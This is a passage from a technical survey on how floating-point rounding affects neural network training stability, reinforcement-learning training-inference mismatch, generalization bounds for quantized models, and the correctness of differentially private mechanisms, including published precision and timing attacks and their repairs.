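Qiu and Yao replayed the training batches from one failed run in the same order, so that every experiment used identical data. They then made parts of the calculation more precise until the failure stopped. They traced the failure to the second layer, where computing the outputs of six of the 12 attention heads in high precision was enough to prevent it. The error arose in the step that multiplies the attention weights by the tokens' value vectors and sums the results.

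Before normalization, a token's attention weight is e^(score − highest score), so the token with the highest score gets a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the program adds their values unscaled. In one of the features that caused trouble, nearly all the values were negative.

Suppose the two values are −2.34375 and −2.359375. Their sum, −4.703125, is exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. Ties normally round up about as often as down, but the running total, which the chip keeps in FP32, also includes small negative contributions from other tokens. If these bring the total to −4.70399, it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.015. Every near-tie of this kind rounds in the negative direction. When the two values sum to a number BF16 can represent, rounding removes only the small contributions, so the error is positive but much smaller.

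The biased error caused an error in the gradient that was always roughly a multiple of the same matrix, across tokens and training steps. These errors therefore accumulated in the weights until training broke down. They would have done less damage if they had pushed the weights in a different direction each time.

When the highest scores tie, the fix subtracts a larger number than usual from all the scores, which keeps every unnormalized attention weight below 1. With this change, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, and a larger version did so for 100,000 steps. Subtracting the same number from all the scores doesn't change attention in exact arithmetic, so the fix's success is strong evidence that rounding caused the explosion. Qiu and Yao saw consistent behaviour on three kinds of chip, but they studied only this one failure, and other models or formats may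 fail for different reasons.

### The floor from which instability grows

Gradient descent can also become unstable in exact arithmetic, and rounding affects when that happens. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step with learning rate a multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − aλ. The distance grows if λ exceeds 2/a, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05. A curvature of 30 then gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the minimum. A curvature of 42 gives −1.1, so the jumps grow by 10% per step.

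During training, the largest curvature tends to rise to this boundary and then stay near it, because the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions. Before the curvature reaches the boundary, the jumps should shrink almost to nothing. In mathematical models without rounding, they shrink by more than fifty orders of magnitude.

In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) found that in FP32 the jumps stop shrinking at about 10^-8, because storing the weights adds rounding errors at every step. In FP64 they shrink to about 10^-16, so after the boundary they take longer to become large enough to matter. If the jumps grow by 10% per step, reaching 0.01 takes about 145 steps from 10^-8 and 338 from 10^-16. The FP64 runs therefore stabilized later, but they settled at the same level.

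The floor was the same for learning rates that differed by several orders of magnitude, which is hard to explain except by rounding. Regis and Chewi's mathematical model predicted the timing accurately once they added a floor to it. The effect may matter less when training uses random batches, because sampling noise is then probably far larger than 10^-8.

### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

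Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The standard formula for the gradient is

gradient of expected reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(answer)),

where π(answer) is the probability the model gives to the answer. The average has to be over answers drawn from π itself, which makes the training on-policy.

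In practice, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients. They load the same weights but use different kernels and round at different points, so the answers come from a slightly different distribution, μ. This makes the training off-policy, so the formula no longer gives the correct gradient. Small differences add up over a long answer. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, an 8,000-token answer is about 3,000 times as probable in one program as in the other. If the direction is random for each token, the two probabilities typically differ by only about 9%.

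*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, a program that generates answers with probabilities matching the training program's to the last bit. The table gives the rewards of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training with VeXact and after training with vLLM, a standard program for generating text. The vLLM run's rewards had reached 0.574 and 0.293 before they began to decline.

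| Program that generated the answers | Final training reward | Final validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

In a test on a smaller model with an ordinary generating program, 17.3% of the tokens' probabilities moved opposite to the direction the update was meant to produce, compared with none with VeXact.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch between training and inference to BF16's low precision. They found that the more precise FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy on these problems. In BF16, a common method called GRPO peaked at 73% in one software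 framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. In FP16, training reached about 99%.

FP16's narrow range is less of a problem at this stage than in the original training, because the sizes of the weights and activations are already established. Very small gradients can still underflow, so programs multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

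But low precision is only part of the explanation. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) stabilized training while staying in BF16. A program that applies an operation f and then g can round to BF16 after each, or keep the result of f in FP32 and round only after g. Programs used for generation often merge operations and round once, while those used for training round twice. When Ke and colleagues removed this difference in the calculation that encodes the tokens' positions, and changed nothing else, training stayed stable on all four models they tried. Each had collapsed in the default setup.

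This change reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22% in the three models they measured, so the size of the mismatch alone can't explain the collapse. Adding precision by keeping FP32 values in one part of the feed-forward layers increased the mismatch in two of the three models. As with flash attention, the pattern of the errors may matter more than their size. Ke and colleagues found that the values at the affected points are spread unevenly between neighbouring BF16 numbers, which could make the rounding errors less random, but they haven't shown that this causes the collapse.

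The remedies differ a good deal in cost.

| Remedy | Reported result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight each answer by π/μ and discard extreme cases | stable in BF16, but peaks at 95% instead of 99% | about 25% more computation |
| Use FP16 in both programs | stable, about 99% | narrower range |
| Generate in FP32, train in BF16 | stable | generation almost three times slower |
| Use the same batch-invariant kernels in both programs | no mismatch, stable | slower kernels |
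| Match the rounding in the position calculation | stable, some mismatch left | 0.9–2.0% more time computing updates |

In theory, reweighting answers by π/μ restores the correct gradient, because it corrects for sampling them from the wrong distribution. But this factor varies so much between long answers that learning becomes slow. Reweighting also leaves the model tuned for the training program, while users get their answers from the generating program.

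Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive. They send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a tiny error can change which ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record each token's subnetworks during generation and reuse them in training.

Matching the arithmetic between generation and training doesn't guarantee on-policy training, because many systems keep generating answers while the weights change. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one batch, or even one answer, can then come from several versions of the model.

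### Large runs in 8 and 4 bits

Despite these problems, low-precision training works at large scale. Chmiel and colleagues list several FP8 runs that had succeeded by 2025. The first used up to 100 billion tokens. The next used 2 trillion and became unstable only late in the run, and its developers fixed the instability with a modified activation function. The largest produced a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

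Their own FP4 run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens. Its final loss was slightly higher than a BF16 model's, as Yun's higher error floor would suggest. A short final phase with BF16 gradients closed the gap, and the two models did equally well on standard tasks.

These runs keep some parts in higher precision, commonly the master copy of the weights and the attention calculation. Chmiel and colleagues chose the rounding rule separately for each part of the calculation. Stochastic rounding lowered the loss when they applied it to the gradients, whose errors would otherwise accumulate over many steps. It raised the loss when they applied it to the weights, or to the activations in the forward pass, so they used round-to-nearest there.

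## Do guarantees about learning and generalization hold with rounded numbers?

A network can reach a low training loss and still do badly on new examples. Its generalization error is the difference between its average loss on the training examples and its expected loss on new examples from the same source. Theorems that bound this difference are the main mathematical reason to trust a network on examples it wasn't trained on. Rounding weakens some of these theorems but makes one kind of guarantee very easy to prove.

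### Learning from examples and learning from averages

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a predictor that is accurate on new ones. A statistical-query learner can query only averages, not individual examples. For instance, it can query the fraction of examples whose first bit is 1 and whose label is 0. Each answer may be off by a small amount.

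Parity is the standard problem that separates learning from examples and learning from averages. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. Learning from examples is easy because each one gives a linear equation about which bits are in the subset, and a few more than n examples are normally enough to solve for it. Averages are almost no help. If the learner guesses a subset and measures how often its parity matches the label on uniformly random inputs, the result is 50% for every wrong guess, even one that is wrong about a single bit. With n = 100, there are 2^100 subsets to try.

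Gradient descent seems to belong with the statistical-query learners, because a gradient is an average over a batch of examples. But an average over a few examples, read precisely enough, contains information about each of them. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how much precision this takes. In their model, the program limits each component of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a grid with spacing r. For batches of b examples, they proved two results:

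- If b is below 1/(8r), gradient descent on a suitable network can do almost exactly as well as any method that learns from examples.
- If b is well above log(n)/r², gradient descent can't learn anything that statistical queries can't.

With r = 2^-8, the first threshold is 32. For 1,000-bit inputs, the second is about 450,000 multiplied by an unspecified constant. The precise condition also includes the logarithms of the numbers of steps and weights. Nobody knows how powerful gradient descent is between the two thresholds.

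The second result holds because the average over b random examples typically differs from the average over the whole source by about 1/√b. If r is much larger than that, rounding hides the difference, and the gradient is no more informative than the answer to a statistical query. In real arithmetic r is 0, so gradient descent can match any example-based learner at every batch size, but in finite precision the proof requires small batches.

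### Reading one example out of an average

The proof of the first result starts with a way to make a gradient answer a question. Let q(x) be 1 if an input has some property and 0 otherwise, and let the model be

f(x) = 1 − q(x) × w,

with w starting at 0. The model outputs 1 for every input, so only examples labelled 0 have a loss. The gradient for w is then minus the fraction of the batch that is labelled 0 and has the property. After one step with a learning rate of 1, w equals that fraction. A similar model handles the examples labelled 1.

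The true fraction is a whole number divided by b. If the error is less than 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest such fraction recovers the exact count. The learner can then use counts to isolate one example. Here is a possible run with batches of 16, using a new batch for each row.

| Bits chosen so far | Examples that match | Of these, next bit is 1 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 9 | choose 1 (probability 9/16) |
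| 1 | 7 | 3 | choose 0 (probability 4/7) |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | read the whole example |

In the last row, only one example matches, so every remaining bit is visible. For each position, the fraction of the batch that matches and has a 1 there is either 1/16 or 0. This produces a random example from the right distribution in a number of steps roughly proportional to n. Once the network has enough examples, it runs the learning algorithm, which its designer built into the initial weights as a circuit.

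Full-batch gradient descent uses all m examples at every step, so the required precision depends on the size of the dataset. The condition becomes r < 1/(8m), so a million examples require r = 2^-23. With r = 2^-8, the full-batch construction works only for datasets of fewer than 32 examples, while the construction with batches of 16 works for datasets of any size.

Abbe and colleagues warn against using this result to explain the success of deep learning, because their networks have a very particular starting point and are very different from the ones people train. The limit for large batches is more general, because it applies to every network and every set of initial weights. But a method counts as successful only if it works whichever way values near a halfway point are rounded, so the limit might not apply to a method that relies on one chip's predictable rounding. The grid is also evenly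 spaced, while floating-point numbers are not.

### What happens when one example changes

Even if gradient descent can learn a task in principle, a particular run may fit its training examples too closely. One way to rule this out is to show that no single example matters much. The uniform stability of a training method is the most that the expected loss on any example can change when we replace one of the n training examples and train again. It is an upper limit on the generalization error, because a network that barely depends on one training example can't do much better on it than on a new one.

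In full-batch gradient descent with exact arithmetic, the replaced example contributes 1/n of the gradient, so each step moves the two runs apart by an amount proportional to 1/n. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, the steps don't magnify existing differences. After T steps, the two runs therefore differ by an amount of order T/n.

*Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) repeats this analysis for weights on an evenly spaced grid, with each update rounded to the grid. The table gives the paper's worst-case results for round-to-nearest, leaving out constants, the learning rate and the grid spacing. Stochastic gradient descent here uses one random example per step.

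| Quantity | Exact arithmetic | Round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch, generalization error | T/n | T/√n |
| Full-batch, stability | T/n | T |
| Stochastic, stability with one weight | T/n | T/n |
| Stochastic, stability with several weights | T/n | T²/n |

The second row means the stability bound for full-batch gradient descent is useless, because it doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows. The generalization error itself still shrinks, though more slowly than before. Shin and Park proved the matching upper bound of T/√n only for data with two possible examples.

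### A counterexample with one weight

Their counterexample has a single weight w. Each example z is 0 or 1, and its loss is −z × w, so every 1 in the data pushes w upward. Suppose the learning rate and the grid spacing are both 0.01, and training starts at w = 0 and runs for 1,000 steps. Changing one of 100 examples from 0 to 1 has the following effect.

| Ones in the data | Exact update | Rounded update | Final w, exact | Final w, rounded |
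|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0050 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.0051 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 10 |

The two updates are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and full-batch gradient descent repeats the same update at every step. With a million examples, increasing the number of ones from 500,000 to 500,001 would still change the final weight from 0 to 10.

The generalization error does shrink, because a random dataset is rarely this close to the boundary. Suppose half of all examples in the source are ones, and a fraction p of the training examples are ones. The generalization error is then w × (p − 0.5). In exact arithmetic w is 10p, while with rounding it is 10 if p is above one half and 0 otherwise. Averaging this error over random datasets gives these values.

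| Examples | Exact | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.0020 |

A hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of 100 in exact arithmetic but only by a factor of 10 with rounding.

The effect depends on a coarse grid. If the spacing were 1,000 times finer, the grid would include both 0.0050 and 0.0051, and rounding would change nothing. With an FP32 master copy of the weights, the grid is usually much finer than the updates, so the theorem is more relevant to training that stores the weights only in a low-precision format.

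### Randomness helps, at a price

Stochastic gradient descent avoids the problem in this case. Each step uses one training example, so the update is either 0 or 0.01, and both values are on the grid. The changed example matters only when the program draws it, which happens about 10 times in 1,000 steps. The average difference in the final weight is therefore 0.1, the same as in exact arithmetic.

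Rounding acts on each weight separately, so with two or more weights it can push two runs apart even when they draw the same examples. Once the runs have drawn the one example that differs between their datasets, they can separate by another grid step at every later step. The chance of drawing it in T steps from n examples is about T/n, and the separation can grow to order T, which gives a bound of order T²/n. This guarantee improves with more data, but it is useful only for short runs. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for 100 steps on a million examples and 1 for 1,000 steps. It is useless for a full pass through the data, which takes a million steps at one example per step.

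Stochastic rounding also fixes the one-weight example. It rounds the update up with a probability of 50% or 51%, so the final weight averages 5.0 or 5.1. But in networks with many weights, it can move two similar runs further apart. Suppose two runs differ by a total distance of 0.01, spread evenly over a million weights. Each weight then differs by 0.00001, a thousandth of the grid spacing. Even if both runs use the same random numbers, about 1,000 weights will round to different grid values, each 0.01 apart. This increases the total distance to 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32.

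Shin and Park use this effect to construct a convex loss whose generalization error after one step is at least proportional to d^(1/4)/n, where d is the number of weights. Exact gradient descent has no such dependence on d. Multiplying the number of weights by a million raises this lower bound by a factor of only about 32.

All these results assume that the program computes gradients exactly and rounds only the updates. Most also assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The results show that the usual proof of stability can fail on a grid, but they don't measure how much rounding harms generalization in real networks.

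### Counting the possible networks

One large advantage of finite precision for learning theory is that a network with d weights of k bits each has at most 2^(kd) settings. This limits both the functions the network can represent and how far its error on the training data is likely to fall below its error on new data.

Take one fixed network and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. On n independent examples, the chance that its average loss falls short of its expected loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens for any of the 2^(kd) networks is at most 2^(kd) times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

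expected loss ≤ training loss + √((kd × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Here is the last term for a million weights and ten million examples. The value of δ hardly matters at this size.

| Bits per weight | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.19 |

At 32 bits the bound is above 1, which makes it useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. With real-valued weights there are infinitely many networks, so counting them gives no bound.

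The bound also applies directly to the deployed network. It counts functions without assuming anything about how a machine computes them, so it needs no separate allowance for rounding. But the execution environment must stay fixed, and the training loss in the formula must be measured on the network as executed. If someone trains in FP32 and then quantizes to 4 bits, the smaller gap applies to the quantized network, whose training loss is probably higher.

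The count treats every setting of the weights alike, but some networks have much shorter descriptions than others. If a code fixed in advance describes a network in L bits, L can replace kd in the formula. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) with using code length this way. If a network can lose weights or precision without performing worse, it should generalize well.

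### Bounds for language models

Early bounds of this type for language models counted each document as one example. Models had so many more weights than documents that only drastically compressed models, which produced poor text, had useful guarantees. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved a version that counts tokens instead. They applied it to LLaMA2 models with weights quantized to 2 bits and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound guarantees that the 7-billion-parameter model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model's at most 58.3%.

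The larger model fits the data better but has a worse guarantee, because its description is about ten times as long. By the formula above, 2 bits per weight add roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. The guarantee applies only to new continuations of passages already in the dataset, not to entirely new passages.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove a later bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, with the same restriction but a smaller gap. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For 3-bit weights, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate a gap of about 1.8. A typical training loss is about 2, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 means the model gives the right token a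 probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 3.8 means about 2%.

Training makes the best use of a fixed computing budget at roughly twenty tokens per weight. If developers keep to that ratio, a fixed number of bits per weight gives the same complexity penalty at every model size. Counting bits this way probably overstates how much large models have learned from their data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, shorten the model's description by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a teacher model trained on real data selects among them. The code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree.

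For models trained at the 20-to-1 ratio, this takes about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds are the best so far for such models, better than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. However, they apply to the student, not to a model trained in the ordinary way. Decoding also requires repeating every training step exactly, so the code specifies a single network only if the arithmetic is reproducible bit for bit.

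### An adjustment that fits in 80 bits

Guarantees become much tighter when training changes only a small part of a model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) trained small adapters for existing models that judge whether another model's output is safe. Since the base model is fixed before anyone looks at the new data, only the adapter counts towards the description.

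Lamb and colleagues' smallest adapter for Llama Guard 3 8B has one trainable number for each of the model's 32 layers. At 2 bits each, these take 64 bits. Giving every layer its own 16-bit scale would add 512 bits, so they used one scale for all the layers, for a total of 80 bits.

On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, adapters of this kind had certified error rates between 16.9% and 22.6% across five judges, with 95% confidence. Standard low-rank adapters, which took at least 800,000 bits, had an error bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. The compact adapters' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher, but most of that increase came from having so few trainable numbers, not from rounding.

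The best precision depended on the amount of data. On the two smaller benchmarks, with 792 and 1,344 examples, 2-bit adapters had the best average guarantees. On the two larger ones, 4 bits did better, because the description was already short compared with the data and the extra rounding error at 2 bits weakened the guarantees more than the saved bits improved them. These guarantees hold only while the judge is given the same kind of data, so a change to the monitored model, its instructions or the users' prompts can invalidate them.

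### When different weights compute the same thing

Counting bits in the stored weights can be misleading if the activations are also quantized. The same weights compute different functions with 4-bit and 8-bit activations. Conversely, two different sets of weights can compute the same function if coarse activations round away the difference. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) therefore count behaviours instead of weights in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*.

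One small test covered all 512 settings of nine binary weights at two activation precisions, for a total of 1,024 implementations. Identifying one of them takes 10 bits. For one task, three of the 1,024 gave the same predictions on all 125 possible inputs, so identifying their shared behaviour took only log2(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits.

The saving was modest for complete four-layer language models with 4-bit weights. In one run with 4-bit activations, merging equivalent sets of weights saved about 3,200 bits and lowered the guaranteed loss from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per token. With 8-bit activations, it saved about 1,460 bits and lowered the guaranteed loss from 0.665 to 0.651. Coarser activations made more sets of weights equivalent, so merging them lowered the guaranteed loss more.

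## Does differentially private training keep its promise on real computers?

Uniform stability limits how much one training example can change a model's expected loss. Differential privacy is stricter. It requires that adding, removing or replacing one person's record barely change the probability of any output, so that nobody can reliably tell from the output whether the record was there. The US Census Bureau adopted it to protect people's responses to the 2020 Census.

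Formally, a randomized program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D' that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D') in S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any output is at most 10.5% more probable with one dataset than with the other. A small δ, such as 10^-5, allows rare exceptions.

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes stochastic gradient descent in two ways. It computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every component of the sum. DP-SGD scales the noise to the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the sum. The privacy losses of the steps add up to a total for the whole run.

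### Outputs that only one dataset can produce

The proof is easiest to follow for Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|x|/λ). If changing one record moves the true answer by at most 1, it shifts the distribution of the noisy answer by at most 1, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). Setting λ = 1/ε gives the guarantee with δ = 0. The proof assumes that the noise can take every real value.

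A computer usually makes Laplace noise by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1, computing −λ × ln U and choosing a sign at random. Suppose λ = 1, the generator can produce only four values of U, and the number format holds only multiples of 0.25.

| U | −ln U | Noise after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.288 | 0.25 or −0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.75 or −0.75 |
| 1/4 | 1.386 | 1.5 or −1.5 |

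The program reports how many people in a dataset have some illness, plus this noise. The true count is 0 in D and 1 in D'.

| Output | Probability from D | Probability from D' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |
| −1.5, −0.75, −0.25, 1.5 | 1/8 each | 0 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −0.5, 1.25, 1.75, 2.5 | 0 | 1/8 each |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In exact arithmetic, this program would satisfy the guarantee with ε = 1. In finite precision, three outputs in four are possible from only one of the datasets, so they reveal which dataset was used. No value of ε fixes this, because e^ε × 0 is 0. The guarantee would hold only with a δ of at least 0.75.

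Adding more noise may not improve privacy. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2013) describes a processor that increases the noise by multiplying it by 4. In binary, the noise then always ends in 00, so the last two digits of the output are those of the true answer.

### The same gaps in real software

Noise computed in FP64 also has gaps, though FP64 has far more values than the toy grid. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives an example with λ = 3 and true counts of 0 and 1. The output 1.5 + 2 × 2^-52 can only come from a count of 1, and the next FP64 number, 1.5 + 3 × 2^-52, only from a count of 0. All four general-purpose systems for private queries then available were open to an attack based on such gaps, including systems designed to block other kinds of leak.

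Gaussian noise is harder to attack, because common samplers turn two uniform random numbers into two noise values at once. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, found ways to run the calculation backwards. With one sampler, for example,

e^(−(s1² + s2²) / 2) × R²

must be a whole number, where s1 and s2 are the two noise values before scaling and R is the number of steps into which the generator divides the range from 0 to 1. The attacker subtracts the answer each candidate dataset would give from the output and checks whether what remains could be noise. Rounding blurs the check, so the attacker also tries neighbouring values and sometimes gets the wrong result.

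Jin and colleagues attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, using a digit classifier with 26,010 weights. The attacker knew two candidate batches of 64 images that differed in one image, saw the noisy gradient and had to decide which batch produced it. The attack was right up to 92.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded more often as the noise increased, because large floating-point numbers are further apart. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 250 and gradients limited to length 1, exact Gaussian noise would have limited any attacker to about 50.2%.

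The attack worked when every image in the batch showed the same digit and the extra image showed a 0. It did no better than guessing when the batch was mixed and the replacement was an ordinary test image. The attacker also needs to see a gradient, as a central server does in federated learning, where clients train on their own data and send the server their updates. Someone who has only the finished model sees the combined effect of hundreds of noisy steps, and this experiment doesn't show that the attack would work in that case. But the usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that every noisy gradient is public, so the proof fails even if the attack doesn't work on the finished model.

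### Good noise, added carelessly

Some libraries responded by improving the noise. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that this wasn't enough for three of them: IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP.

The problem comes from adding the noise to the true answer. In a decimal format with three significant digits, if the true answer is 0 and the noise is 0.0123, the output is 0.0123. If the true answer is 1, the noise has to be about −0.988 to give a similar output. Noise values of that size are 0.001 apart, so the output can be 0.012 or 0.013 but never 0.0123. An output with extra digits therefore rules out 1 as the true answer. In the three libraries, with Laplace noise of scale 1, about 25% of outputs revealed in this way that the true answer was 0.

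### When one record changes the sum too much

Even perfectly sampled noise doesn't give the promised privacy if it is scaled to too low a sensitivity. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found that essentially every library calculated the sensitivity of a sum as if addition were exact.

The construction is small enough to work out in BF16. A dataset has five values, each between 1.015625 and 1.0234375. The first four are at the lower limit, and the fifth is at either the lower or the upper limit.

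| Last value | Exact sum | BF16 sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.015625 | 5.078125 | 5.0625 |
| 1.0234375 | 5.0859375 | 5.09375 |
| Difference | 0.0078125 | 0.03125 |

The first four additions are exact. The last is rounded down in one case and up in the other, which makes the difference four times as large as it should be. Noise scaled to the exact difference would give a privacy loss of 4ε instead of ε. With n values, the same construction can multiply the sensitivity by n − 1, as long as n isn't too large for the format. More accurate ways of summing, such as Kahan summation, don't prevent this, because a single rounding at the end is enough to cause it.

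In one experiment with a supposed ε of 0.5, Casacuberta and colleagues identified the right dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. With a correct mechanism, no attacker could be right more than about 62% of the time. The datasets were contrived, but an analyst who can write custom queries can turn real records into such a dataset.

DP-SGD also sums clipped gradients. Casacuberta and colleagues expect that an attacker who can choose the loss function could exploit this sum, even on very small datasets if the arithmetic has low precision, but they didn't test this. The possibility deserves attention because PyTorch's instructions show how to run Opacus with the model in BF16, a low-precision format.

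### Restating the theorem for machine numbers

A simple repair for the toy grid is to let the noise take every multiple of 0.25, with probability proportional to e^(−|noise|). Both datasets can now produce every output, and changing the count by 1 changes each output's probability by a factor of at most e. The guarantee with ε = 1 holds exactly, because the proof now applies to the numbers the program uses.

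Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, keeps floating-point noise but rounds the result to a coarse grid and limits it to between −B and B. In FP64 it satisfies the guarantee with

ε + 2^-49 × B × ε

in place of ε, provided that the program computes logarithms with correct rounding. The theorem became true again once its statement included the rounding, and the correction is negligible in FP64. It is larger in small formats. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, computed the exact probability of every output in FP16 for true answers of 0 and 1. With a nominal ε of 1 and B = 10, they verified the guarantee at ε = 1.06. The same tool took as little as 6 seconds to find an output of the ordinary Laplace program that only one of the two answers could produce. The cost of snapping is accuracy, since its grid is about as coarse as the noise. In the FP16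 test, it had only 22 possible outputs.

Haney and colleagues use interval refining to avoid a coarse grid. Their program computes only enough digits of the noisy value to know how it would round. For Laplace noise centered at 0 with λ = 1, and rounding up to a multiple of 0.25, a run might go like this.

| Random bits so far | Noisy value is between | Can the program stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and infinity | no |
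| 10 | 0 and 0.693 | no |
| 101 | 0.288 and 0.693 | no |
| 1010 | 0.288 and 0.470 | yes, the output is 0.5 |

The output has the same distribution as the true answer plus exact noise, rounded afterwards. The rounding leaves ε unchanged, because processing a private output without using the data again can't make it less private. The distribution has to be centred on the true answer from the start, since adding the noise afterwards would bring back the precision leak. The method is slow. Haney and colleagues' program drew 30,000 samples per second, so one DP-SGD step on a network with 100 million weights would take nearly an hour.

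Sums need a separate repair. One option is to convert the values to integers on a fixed grid, add them without overflow, add integer noise and then convert back. This restores the textbook sensitivity but adds a small rounding error to the answer. The other option is to keep floating-point sums and increase the noise. If rounding changes any sum by at most r, the sensitivity rises by at most 2r, as Gazeau and colleagues point out. Murray's certifier makes the same kind of allowance for rounding in a robustness margin.

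### Noise that takes longer when it is larger

The time it takes to generate noise on a discrete grid can reveal the size of the noise. One common method simulates coin flips until the first success and uses the number of flips as the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer. Jin and colleagues found that the average time rose linearly with the size of the noise, both in this method and in a different one from Google's library.

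They then used the timing of a private sum to guess which of two datasets had produced it. They were right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% at larger values. An attacker who ignores the timing and picks whichever true sum is closer to the output does about as well, guessing right with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2) / 2, which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The dependence on time is real and breaks the guarantee against anyone who can measure it, but this experiment doesn't show that it helped the attack much.

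Making every noise draw take the same time added 10.5% to the running time in one test. Generating the noise in advance also works. DP-SGD is less exposed, because an observer sees only the total time for thousands or millions of draws.

### What the training libraries do

The discrete Gaussian is the best-known repair for DP-SGD that comes with a proof. It requires gradients whose values lie on a grid, and rounding them to that grid raises the sensitivity by up to h × √d / 2, where h is the grid spacing and d is the number of weights. With 100 million weights and a spacing of 0.0001, the increase can reach 0.5, which would raise the sensitivity from a typical limit of 1 to 1.5. A finer grid reduces the increase but requires more random bits.

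Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, round the noisy gradient rather than the original gradient. They shift the rounding grid by a random amount, which the attacker may know, to keep rounding from biasing the result in one direction. As in interval refining, the program picks the grid point directly, with the same probability that the gradient plus exact Gaussian noise would round to it. The existing privacy proofs for DP-SGD then apply unchanged. A grid spacing equal to the noise's standard deviation increases the total error by only about 4%.

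They compared the cost with ordinary DP-SGD, using cryptographically secure random numbers for both repairs.

| Noise | Extra training time, small image network | Extra training time, BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete Gaussian | about 45% | about 320% |
| Dithered Gaussian | 3–7% | 3–7% |

The new method matched the accuracy of ordinary DP-SGD. It is still vulnerable to timing attacks. Its proof also takes the sensitivity of the gradient sum as given, so the method doesn't correct errors in that sum.

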